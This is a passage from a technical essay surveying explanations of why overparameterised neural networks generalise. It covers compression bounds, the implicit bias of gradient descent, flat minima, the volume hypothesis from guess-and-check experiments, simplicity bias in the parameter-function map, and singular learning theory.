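Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-authored much of this work, argues from these bounds that the random-label experiments did not require rethinking generalisation. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, he writes that theorists already had the tools to understand how overparameterised networks generalise.

Wilson's central idea is the soft inductive bias, in which every function is allowed but training favours simple ones when they fit the data equally well. The traditional way to avoid overfitting is instead to exclude complicated functions from the class. His example is a polynomial with 150 powers of x, trained with a penalty that grows rapidly with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the smallest penalty uses only the first two coefficients, so the polynomial predicts well. If the data are pure noise, it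 uses the higher powers and fits the noise perfectly. The polynomial's behaviour is not considered mysterious, yet it resembles that of Zhang and colleagues' networks.

He thinks textbooks missed this because they penalised all the coefficients equally. Under the prior this penalty implies, a high-degree polynomial is unlikely to produce realistic data, so polynomials of intermediate degree look best. With a prior that favours low powers, there may be no reason to limit the degree.

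Wilson makes a similar argument about double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. This also happens in linear models. Once a model is large enough to fit all the training data, making it larger no longer reduces the training error, but it can make the trained model more compressible. Lotfi and colleagues' bounds then fall along with the test error.

He also points to Gaussian processes, models that define a probability distribution over functions. A Gaussian process fitted exactly to CIFAR-10 with some labels altered still generalises reasonably, but its performance gets steadily worse as more labels are altered. The probability that its prior would generate the training labels also falls, so the corresponding PAC-Bayes bound gets worse.

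Wilson has shown that models other than neural networks can also overfit noise without ruinous effects, and that bounds based on a prior can distinguish real labels from random ones. He does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. He thinks neural networks are distinctive partly because they can learn useful representations of data and apply them across many kinds of problem.

His claim that these bounds describe harmless overfitting needs a qualification, because a model's description length includes any noise it has memorised. For example, the kernel methods fitted MNIST with 80% of its labels random. Even someone who knows the true digits needs 3.14 bits on average to record each label in that dataset. A function that fits all n training labels therefore takes at least 3.14n bits to describe, and its prior weight is at most 2^(−3.14n).

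A function with population error ε fits n examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the prior weight gives the lowest bound that description length could give, which is ε = 1 − 2^(−3.14), or 0.89, for any number of examples. Guessing gives an error of 0.90, and the kernel methods' actual error was close to 0.72. The bound rises with the noise, as it should, but it reflects almost none of what the kernel methods learned. It cannot take into account that memorised noise may do no harm on new inputs.

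### Does compressibility explain anything?

A compression bound starts from a network already found to be compressible, and does not explain why training on real data produced such a network. The bound depends only on the final model, so it would be the same if the weights had been found by luck. Zhu and colleagues rely on this when they use a large teacher to find good answers, since the bound counts only the student's complexity.

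A small bound also doesn't show that the network itself has a soft preference for simplicity. The theorist chooses P(h), and Wilson stresses that the learner need not use the same prior. A learner biased towards complicated functions would get an equally good guarantee if it happened to output a simple one that fitted the data. Showing that simplicity explains why networks generalise also requires explaining why training favours it. Wilson calls the stronger compression bias of larger networks "a fascinating open question", and tentatively suggests that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights.

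The best reply is that an explanation can have two parts, and these bounds prove one of them. If a network fits its training data and has a short description under a prior fixed in advance, it will very probably do well on new data from the same source. This is not circular, because one can measure the training error and the length of the description without test data. A network trained on random labels does not meet both conditions, as Shah's argument requires. Wilson can fairly add that the bounds show in what sense an enormous network can be simple. Zhang and colleagues said in 2016 that nobody had yet done this.

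Experiments that train networks in a small random subspace strengthen this reply. If a network does well when training adjusts only a short list of numbers, the data must have a rule that this kind of network can express briefly and that training can find. Such a list could not store random labels, because it has far fewer possible settings than there are ways to label the data. The experiments are therefore evidence about real data as well as about the compressed network.

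The reply is weaker when the prior was already fitted to much of the data, as in Bazinet and colleagues' experiments, because the short description then covers only the last few adjustments. It also applies more directly to the compressed network than to the original. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary ResNet18 classified about 94% of the test images correctly and the compressed network about 85%. Differences in training may account for some of that gap, but the compressed network's short description cannot explain the original's extra nine points of accuracy.

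## Does gradient descent select the networks that generalise?

Compression bounds don't explain why training finds a network that generalises rather than one that fits the same examples but predicts badly. Networks of the second kind certainly exist. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 11 examples from a toy problem, using a "poisoned" loss that also rewarded wrong answers on five test examples. The networks learned to fit the training examples and get the test examples wrong. They also report that LeNet, an image classifier with over 10,000 weights, can fit its whole training set while misclassifying 10,000 test images.

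Ordinary training doesn't end at networks like these. A popular explanation is that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards some solutions that fit the data over others, although the loss doesn't distinguish between them. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reports a common belief that this bias is a key factor in generalisation, but adds that the theoretical understanding is still limited. Theorists do know exactly what the bias is for linear models.

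### The shortest solution

Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and the label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient of the squared error ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the input (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 2). If the weights start at zero, they can only reach multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2). Its length is √5, about 2.24, and every other solution is longer.

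The general proof has the same structure. With training inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the gradient is

Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough to converge, the final weight vector w is therefore also a weighted sum of the training inputs. Let v be any other solution. Both vectors give the same answers on the training set, so (v − w)·xᵢ = 0 for every i. It follows that v − w is perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras's theorem

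‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²

So v is longer than w, which makes w the minimum-norm solution.

The result depends on the starting point. From (2, 0), gradient descent in the example ends at (2.6, 1.2), the solution nearest to where it began. The result also depends on the units of the inputs. With the weights (1, 2), the second input contributes 4 to the prediction of 5. If we had recorded that input in units twice as large, so that its value was 1, gradient descent would have reached (2.5, 2.5) and the two inputs would have contributed equally. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, explain that features with larger values need smaller weights, so the minimum-norm solution relies on them more. They attribute this part of the bias to the model's design, since the designer chooses the features and their scale.

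### The widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin on an example. This loss falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. If a linear classifier separates the two classes, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weight vector minimises it. The classifier's answers depend only on the direction of its weight vector.

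Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what this direction is. Their theorem covers linear classifiers without an intercept, data that such a classifier can separate, and smooth losses that decay exponentially, as the logistic loss does. With a fixed and sufficiently small step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

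where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than ln ln t, so the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ wherever they started. This is the widest-margin solution that a support vector machine finds.

The exponential decay produces this result. Once the margins are large, an example with margin m pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^(−m). If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first pulls about 7 times as hard as the second. When the weights have doubled in length, the margins are 20 and 24, and the first pulls about 55 times as hard. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins have any influence, and the weights turn in the direction that increases those margins.

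The weights turn very slowly towards their limiting direction. Over t steps, the loss shrinks like 1/t, but the distance from that direction usually shrinks like 1/ln t, so halving the distance that remains after a million steps takes about a trillion steps. Soudry and colleagues think this helps explain why classifiers can keep improving long after their training error reaches zero. This slow convergence also means that a classifier trained for a realistic time may still be some way from the widest margin.

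Deeper networks need further conditions. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to linear networks of any depth, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. They require a loss that decays faster than any power of the margin, and show that the result fails for some losses that decay more slowly. For nonlinear networks, *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites work by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li on homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without intercepts have this property. After a homogeneous network has fitted its training set, a smoothed version of its margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, keeps growing. Lyu and Li saw this growth on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their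 theorem doesn't guarantee that the margin reaches the largest value the network allows.

These theorems partly explain why gradient descent finds networks with large margins, a question Bartlett and colleagues left open. But they assume nothing about where the labels came from. If a linear classifier can separate randomly labelled data, gradient descent still approaches the widest margin, and the classifier predicts no better than chance on new data. So by Shah's argument, the bias towards large margins cannot explain generalisation without some further fact about the labels.

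### A target that defeats the bias

To see what that fact must be, we can change Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem so that the bias becomes harmful. There are still 100 training examples, each with 10,000 noise inputs whose squares sum to about 1. The signal is now a single extra input, equal to 0.007 for one class and −0.007 for the other. A classifier that uses only this input is always right on both training and new examples.

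Gradient descent does not find the perfect classifier, whose boundary passes within 0.007 of every training example. A classifier can combine the noise inputs to keep its boundary about 0.1 away from all 100 training examples, and gradient descent approaches this wider margin. Up to an overall scale, the signal then adds only 0.005 to the margin on a new example, while the noise adds 0 ± 0.1, so the classifier is wrong about 48% of the time.

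Coordinate descent, a different optimiser, solves the same problem perfectly. It changes one weight at a time, always choosing the one with the steepest slope. At the start, all the weights are zero and, ignoring a factor common to all the slopes, the slope for the signal weight is 100 × 0.007, or 0.7. The slopes for the 10,000 noise weights scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest is about 0.4. Coordinate descent therefore changes the signal weight. This raises the margin on every training example equally, so the signal weight still has the steepest slope at every later step.

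The ranking reverses if the signal is ten times as large and spread evenly over all 10,000 noise inputs. Gradient descent is now almost never wrong, because the total signal is strong enough and gradient descent performs the same however the inputs are rotated. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent with small steps also approaches a widest-margin solution, but with the length of the weight vector measured by the sum of its absolute values. Such a solution needs at most 100 of the inputs, one for each training example. Any 100 inputs contain so little of the signal that a linear classifier using only those is wrong at least 24% of the time.

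So a preference for short weight vectors helps if the label depends on large features or on many features together, and hurts if it depends on one small feature among many larger ones. Soudry and colleagues warn that other optimisers, such as the widely used Adam, also change the bias.

The match does not have to be exact. Lavie and colleagues fitted polynomials to three target functions and varied how strongly the scaling of the terms favoured low powers. When the model had fewer coefficients than examples, the scaling made no difference, because only one solution minimised the training error. When it had more coefficients than examples, the scaling could raise or lower the test error, but a wide range of scalings worked about equally well.

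### Flat minima

Another explanation is that gradient descent favours flat minima over sharp ones, where small changes to the weights raise the training loss a lot. Training on small batches makes each step noisy, and the noise may push the weights out of sharp minima. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose trace the idea that flat minima generalise better to a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They consider the tendency fairly robust, despite counterexamples that Laurent Dinh and colleagues published in 2017.

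Dinh and colleagues object that one can make a minimum sharper without changing the function. For example, a network with a single hidden unit, whose output is v × max(0, ux), can fit one training example with input 1 and label 1 using either u = 1, v = 1 or u = 10, v = 0.1. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well. But adding 0.1 to v raises the first network's output on the training example from 1 to 1.1, for a squared error of 0.01, and the second's from 1 to 2, for a squared error of 1. Larger values of u, with v = 1/u, make the minimum as sharp as one likes. The same rescaling works in any ReLU network, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing another's by it leaves the output unchanged (with any intercepts adjusted to match).

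Sharpness therefore cannot by itself determine how well a network generalises. It might still be a useful guide among networks that ordinary training produces, since training does not rescale the layers so extremely. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, compared training with small and large batches. The large-batch networks had minima 11.8 times as sharp, measured by the greatest curvature of the loss, and generalised 1.61 percentage points worse. This is weak evidence that flatness causes generalisation, because batch size can affect things other than sharpness.

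The effect is also only a percentage point or two, which is too small to explain why networks generalise at all. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) makes this criticism of earlier work on flatness, which compared good solutions with slightly better ones.

### Training without gradients

If gradient descent is responsible for generalisation, networks trained without it should generalise badly. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues trained an image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two methods that use no gradients. The results differed, but every method generalised far better than a linear model. All 13 methods could still be biased towards networks that generalise.

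Chiang and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a "guess and check" procedure, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and redraws them all until the network fits the training set. Nothing in this procedure favours one fitting network over another. They applied it to LeNet with two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training examples. Larger training sets would take too long, since even 32 random yes-or-no guesses are all correct only about once in four billion attempts.

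Chiang and colleagues found that these networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Their volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that do not. On this view, SGD succeeds because good solutions are the easiest to find. For ten classes and up to 1,000 examples, they used other gradient-free methods and again got similar results, but acknowledged that those experiments do not test the hypothesis directly.

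Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights, and said SGD would otherwise do much better. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem with how the SGD networks were initialised. They trained LeNet to tell 0 from 7 using 16 MNIST images and, for each method, collected 2,000 networks that fit these images.

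| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform, −1 to 1 | 82.8 |
| SGD | Uniform, −1 to 1 | 83.6 |
| SGD | Standard, smaller | 96.3 |

Chiang and colleagues used starting weights so large that the network's outputs are large too. As soon as the network fits the training set, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD almost stops while the margins are still small. Smaller starting weights let SGD continue. The size of the weights makes no difference to guess and check, because rescaling a layer does not change the network's predictions. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found, SGD improved the test accuracy of nearly all of them.

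SGD clearly has a helpful bias here, but randomly chosen networks already achieve most of its advantage over chance. Guessing would be right about half the time. SGD beats that by 46 percentage points, and randomly chosen networks beat it by about 33.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then used the two methods to find out why network size matters. If changing the network's design affects both methods alike, the design itself is probably the cause, whereas an effect on SGD alone must involve the optimiser. They tested LeNet, a plain fully connected network and a small ResNet on pairs of classes such as birds and ships. The training sets had at most 32 images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. For each size and method, they averaged over 100 networks that fit the training data, and they repeated this with four different training samples.

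Making networks wider improved SGD's accuracy but hardly changed the accuracy of guess and check. It also didn't change the probability that a random network fits the training set. In LeNet, SGD reached larger margins as width increased, so the benefit of width seems to come from the optimiser's bias.

By contrast, adding layers made guess and check less accurate, and SGD's accuracy either fell or stayed the same. Random networks with more layers were also less likely to fit the training set. Peleg and Hein attribute the loss of accuracy to the architecture, but they limit this claim to very small training sets because deeper networks often do better with plenty of data.

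Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess and check also improves with wider networks. The two papers disagree because they compare losses across widths in different ways. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the size of the weights, while Peleg and Hein divided them by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input. Among networks with similar losses, accuracy rises with width under the first method and falls under the second. Peleg and Hein's main conclusion is more reliable because it is based on average accuracy, which requires neither adjustment.

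### What happens with more data?

Real networks train on many more than 32 images. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reached 600 images by replacing guess and check with a method from statistical physics. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy.

Their algorithm, Wang–Landau, moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it reaches a combination of accuracies, it raises its estimate of how common that combination is and becomes less likely to return to it. This pushes it towards rare combinations, such as a perfect fit to the training set, which random guessing would almost never find. When it visits all the combinations about equally often, its estimates show how common each one is relative to the others. The largest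 runs took several weeks.

The table gives test accuracies in percent for a network with 75,958 weights that sorts images into ten classes. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all the weight settings that fit the training set.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
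| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Gradient descent's lead fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on MNIST, and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. They think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, the typical network with a low training loss generalised at least as well as one trained with carefully tuned SGD, though in one case this stopped being true once the network was wide enough.

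Pakman and colleagues' figures support this conclusion less clearly if we compare error rates as ratios. On MNIST, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by gradient descent when both had 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600. Gradient descent's lead in percentage points shrank because both error rates fell. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio did fall, from 1.7 to 1.4. With a deeper network on MNIST, the lead in percentage points grew from 8.3 to 12.6 between 300 and 600 images. It is therefore uncertain whether the lead would vanish with MNIST's full 60,000 images. Pakman and colleagues also trained with Adam and a technique for two-valued weights, so the comparison may not apply to ordinary gradient descent.

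The effects of width and depth also vary between studies. Widening Pakman and colleagues' networks slightly raised the accuracy of the typical random network in five of six comparisons, and adding a layer had mixed effects. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified problem in which a product of several matrices has to match a limited set of measurements. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as their number, the depth, increases. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth.

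None of these results shows that gradient descent is necessary for generalisation. Even without an optimiser, a typical network that fits 600 MNIST images classifies 75% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that randomly chosen networks can generalise when a much smaller network describes the data. Explaining this part of neural networks' success requires examining how much of the weight space corresponds to each function a network can compute.

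## Do simple functions take up more of parameter space?

A network's weights determine the function it computes, but many settings of the weights can produce the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from settings to functions. If some functions have far more settings than others, a network with random weights is far more likely to compute them. The volume hypothesis then holds only if, among the functions that fit the training data, those with the most settings also generalise.

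### Why one function has many settings

One small example is a network with one input x and one hidden unit, whose output is v × max(0, ux), where the weights u and v can each be −1, 0 or 1. Five of the nine settings output 0 for every input because at least one weight is 0. The other four each compute a different function.

A second hidden unit raises the number of settings to 81. The function max(0, x) needs one unit and has 10 settings, because either unit can compute it while the other contributes nothing, which can happen in five ways. The function |x| needs both units and has only 2 settings. The difference is much larger in networks with more inputs. With 100 inputs, a unit that contributes to the output needs suitable values for all 101 of its weights, but a unit contributes nothing if its output weight is 0, whatever the other 100 are.

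*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general example. Suppose each 1,000-bit string describes a function, and everything after the first end marker is ignored. If a function's description takes 20 bits including the marker, the other 980 bits can be anything, so about one string in a million describes that function. The proportion would be the same for billion-bit strings. But if we allow only strings that stop at the marker, each description counts once, and a random choice no longer favours short ones. The bias comes from how parameters encode functions, and a different encoding could remove it.

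### Sampling random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the bias in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. If all the functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice.

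Instead, the counts closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function of rank r has probability 1/(r ln N), where N is the number of possible functions. Since ln N is about 89, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the millionth most common about one in 89 million. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though no sample could be large enough to check this. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

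The common functions were all simple, as measured by how far a standard compression method can shorten the list of 128 outputs. They also tended to have short Boolean expressions. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a result in information theory, which gives an upper limit on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The limit rules out common functions that are complicated, but it allows simple functions to be rare, and it does not prove that any particular map is biased. The evidence for a strong bias in networks therefore comes mainly from sampling.

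A larger test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network. The more probable a network's labelling of the images was, the fewer of its labels could be changed by slightly altering an image's pixels.

The bias helps only if the correct function is simple too. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on more complex functions, its error on unseen inputs rose, and it did not generalise well on random functions. Their explanation passes Shah's test because it includes a claim about the data, that real-world functions have low complexity.

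They also turned the measurements into a PAC-Bayes bound, whose main term depends on the probability that a random network fits every training label. They estimated this probability with a Gaussian process, which random networks approach as they get wider. The table gives errors and bounds in percent for 10,000 training images, with each dataset's ten classes merged into two groups.

| Network | MNIST, error | MNIST, bound | Fashion-MNIST, error | Fashion-MNIST, bound | CIFAR-10, error | CIFAR-10, bound |
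|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.3 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| Fully connected | 3.1 | 16.9 | 7.0 | 18.8 | 34.1 | 51.8 |

The bound for the convolutional network implies that the MNIST labels had a prior probability of about 10^−620, far higher than the average of 10^−3,010 for random labels. For CIFAR-10 the figure was about 10^−2,880, so the prior favoured the true labels much less, and the bound is barely better than guessing. When the researchers randomised some of the labels, the bounds rose with the error.

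### Does training find functions in proportion to their volume?

These bounds apply to trained networks only if training picks roughly at random among the networks that fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on their seven-input network. They compared how often Adam and a variant of SGD found each function with how often random sampling would, which they again approximated with a Gaussian process. The probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, but the researchers said the question needed much more work.

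In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Chris Mingard, Valle Pérez and colleagues studied several standard networks and datasets. They estimated the probability that a network trained to zero error with SGD ends at a given function, and compared it with that function's share of the random networks that fit the same data. The two probabilities correlated well, and the same small fraction of functions accounted for most of both. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the networks' inductive bias.

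A reviewer of *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, a forum post about this research, suggests a simple model of the result in which training behaves like guess and check with weights drawn from the starting distribution. The reviewer thinks the model is basically accurate and that any bias from SGD is relatively weak.

That conclusion is too strong for small training sets. In Peleg and Hein's experiment with 16 digits, random networks made nearly five times as many errors as those trained by SGD from standard starting weights. When probabilities span many orders of magnitude, they can still correlate well even if SGD makes the best functions several times as likely as random sampling does. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, limits the claim to wide networks. He finds that SGD and random sampling no longer match when networks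 learn features, that is, when training changes how they represent their inputs.

### The bias depends on the network

Mingard's thesis, which includes the work published as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), also shows that increasing the spread of the starting weights can weaken the preference for simple functions. The increase moves a network from an ordered regime, where a = 1 in the limit above, to a chaotic one, where a is smaller.

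A small reduction in a has a large effect because there are many more complicated functions than simple ones. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has probability 2^(−aK), their total probability is 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, every level of complexity has the same total probability. With a = 0.8, functions of complexity 120 are together a million times as likely as functions of complexity 20. Chaotic networks generalise poorly for this reason. In the extreme case of infinitely deep chaotic networks with tanh units, all functions are equally likely, so the training data provide no information about unseen inputs.

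Mingard also argues that a prior following Zipf's law is necessary for efficient learning. If the probabilities fall more slowly with rank, some error always remains, and if they fall faster, the learner cannot fit many possible targets.

What counts as simple also depends on the network. Mingard studied a network with discrete weights that corresponds exactly to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of conditions joined by "or", each joining some inputs (or their opposites) by "and". The prior gives exponentially more weight to functions with short formulas. Parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are 1, can be computed in one line of code, but for seven inputs its formula needs 64 conditions that each mention all seven, and networks generalise badly on it. The assumption that real data are simple is therefore too vague, because the data must be simple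 in the sense that matches the network's prior.

### A counting theorem

Buzaglo and colleagues avoid a general definition of simplicity by assuming that a narrow "teacher" network gives the correct yes-or-no label for every input. They consider a wider "student" network whose weights are drawn at random until it fits the training set. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero.

Let p be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. Guess and check will then need about 1/p draws at most, and we can imagine making all these draws before seeing the data. The procedure therefore chooses from a class of about 1/p functions, and the finite-class bound for exact fits limits its error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's population error is below ε if the number of examples is more than

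[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε

A student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's and the rest have no effect. If each unit also has a scaling weight that can switch it off, then

ln(1/p) ≤ Σ (d*ᵢ d*ᵢ₋₁ + 2dᵢ) ln Q

where d*ᵢ and dᵢ are the widths of layer i in the teacher and the student. The teacher's width enters as a product, but the student's only as a sum, so the student can be far larger than the teacher at a modest cost. Without the scaling weights the cost is higher, because the weights from every unused unit to the used ones must be zero.

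The theorem requires only that a small network exists, whereas a compression bound requires a short description of the trained network itself. But no one knows whether suitable teachers exist for real photographs. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that, on ImageNet, their formula would guarantee ResNet18's actual error of about 30% if the teacher had at most about 241,000 weights, and ResNet50's error of 25% if it had at most about 159,000. They acknowledge that they cannot check for such teachers, partly because small networks are hard to train. Even on MNIST, no known network gets every image right.

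### Deep lifts

Madhow and Wang extend the theorem to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. With such weights, exact copies of a small network have zero volume in parameter space, so the proof must also count networks that compute nearly the same function.

They assume that a network of width w and depth d, which they call a witness, matches the correct output to within τ/2 on every possible input. They then draw the weights of a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly between −M and M, on the condition that it fits all n training examples to within τ. With high probability, the chance that the larger network's output on a new input is wrong by more than τ is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

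For example, let w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, with one input and one output. Then wdWD is 300,000, whereas the large network has 9,012,000 weights, 30 times as many. The proof has four steps:

1. Add layers to the small network that pass their values on unchanged, until it has ten layers. It now has 1,020 weights.
2. Put this network in ten of the 1,000 units in each layer of the large one. Switch off each of the other 990 units with a strongly negative bias and tiny weights on its connections from the inputs or from those ten units. A switched-off unit outputs zero, so the weights on its outgoing connections can take any value. This restricts 101,010 weights and leaves the other 8.9 million free.
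3. Each restricted weight can vary within a small interval without changing the output much. If every interval covers at least 1/q of the allowed range, these good networks fill at least q^(−101,010) of the weight space.
4. A network with an error rate above t fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−tn). On average, therefore, bad networks that fit the data fill at most e^(−tn) of the space. They are a negligible share of all the fitting networks once t is well above 101,010 × ln q / n.

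The factor of d in the rate comes from ln q, because the layers can magnify small changes to the weights. If the inputs and weights are at most 1 and τ is 0.01, ln q can be about 65 under the theorem's formula. The guarantee is then vacuous with fewer than about 6.6 million examples, even for this function of a single number. The theorem shows why the number of examples a huge network needs need not grow with its total number of weights, but it does not give useful error rates for real networks.

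The bound also grows in proportion to W, but widening Peleg and Hein's random networks hardly changed their accuracy, so the bound probably overstates how much width harms generalisation.

Madhow and Wang also allow for m wrong training labels. Their proof adds narrow spikes to the small network. Each spike fits one wrong label and has little effect elsewhere. The rate becomes W(wD + m)d/n, again ignoring logarithms. With W = 1,000 and 1% of labels wrong, Wm/n alone is 10, so the theorem cannot explain how very wide networks tolerate that many wrong labels.

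The theorem assumes that a small, reasonably stable network describes the data. This assumption does not refer to the large network's success, and it is false for random labels on a large enough collection of images. But nobody can directly measure the size of the smallest such network, and familiar assumptions do not always make it small. For functions with β bounded derivatives and p inputs, the theorem gives an average error of order n^(−β/(β+2p)). With β = 2 and p = 10, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. Smoothness alone therefore cannot explain how networks learn from photographs with thousands of pixels.

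### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory that measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Singular learning theory concerns Bayesian learners, which do not settle on one setting w but weight every setting in proportion to

φ(w) × exp(−nL(w))

where φ is the prior, n is the number of examples and L is the average training loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This weighting is the posterior. The free energy of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of its total weight, so the learner prefers regions with low free energy. For large n, it is approximately

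nL + λ ln n

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. In a regular model, where different settings always compute different functions and the loss is shaped like a bowl around its minimum, λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are singular, which means they break these conditions, and λ can be much smaller. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) relates it to the flatness of the loss.

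The simplest example is a model that predicts abx from an input x, when the correct answer is always 0. If x² averages 1, the expected squared error is (ab)². This error is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point. The table compares this error with the regular loss a² + b² for a and b between −1 and 1.

| Loss at most | Share of settings, a² + b² | Share of settings, (ab)² |
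|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.79% |

For a² + b², the settings with loss at most ε fill a disc of area πε. The area is proportional to ε¹, so λ = 1, which is half the number of parameters. For (ab)², the area is 4√ε × [1 + ½ ln(1/ε)]. The power of ε is ½, so λ = ½. The logarithm comes from the point where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross, and it lowers the free energy slightly more.

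The free-energy formula implies a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one region has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.02. With n examples, the second region's lower loss reduces its free energy by 0.02n relative to the first, while its higher λ adds 40 ln n. The learner therefore selects the simpler region until it has about 20,000 examples, then switches to the more accurate one.

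The same coefficient, λ, determines how well the learner predicts. If the model can represent the true distribution, the Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). For a regular model with 9 million parameters and 50,000 examples, λ/n would be 90, which is too large for the formula to be useful. If λ were 500 instead, the excess would be 0.01. The gap between training and test loss depends on a separate quantity, the singular fluctuation, according to *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025).

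Nobody can calculate λ exactly for large networks, but researchers estimate it by sampling. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual method, which adds a penalty for moving away from the trained weights and samples nearby weights with a noisy form of gradient descent.

### Does singular learning theory explain generalisation?

*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an online introduction to the theory, attributes generalisation to the shape of the set of lowest-loss settings. But in online discussions in 2026, a defender of the theory agreed with critics that it does not yet explain why networks trained by SGD generalise, though they disagreed about how much of the explanation is missing.

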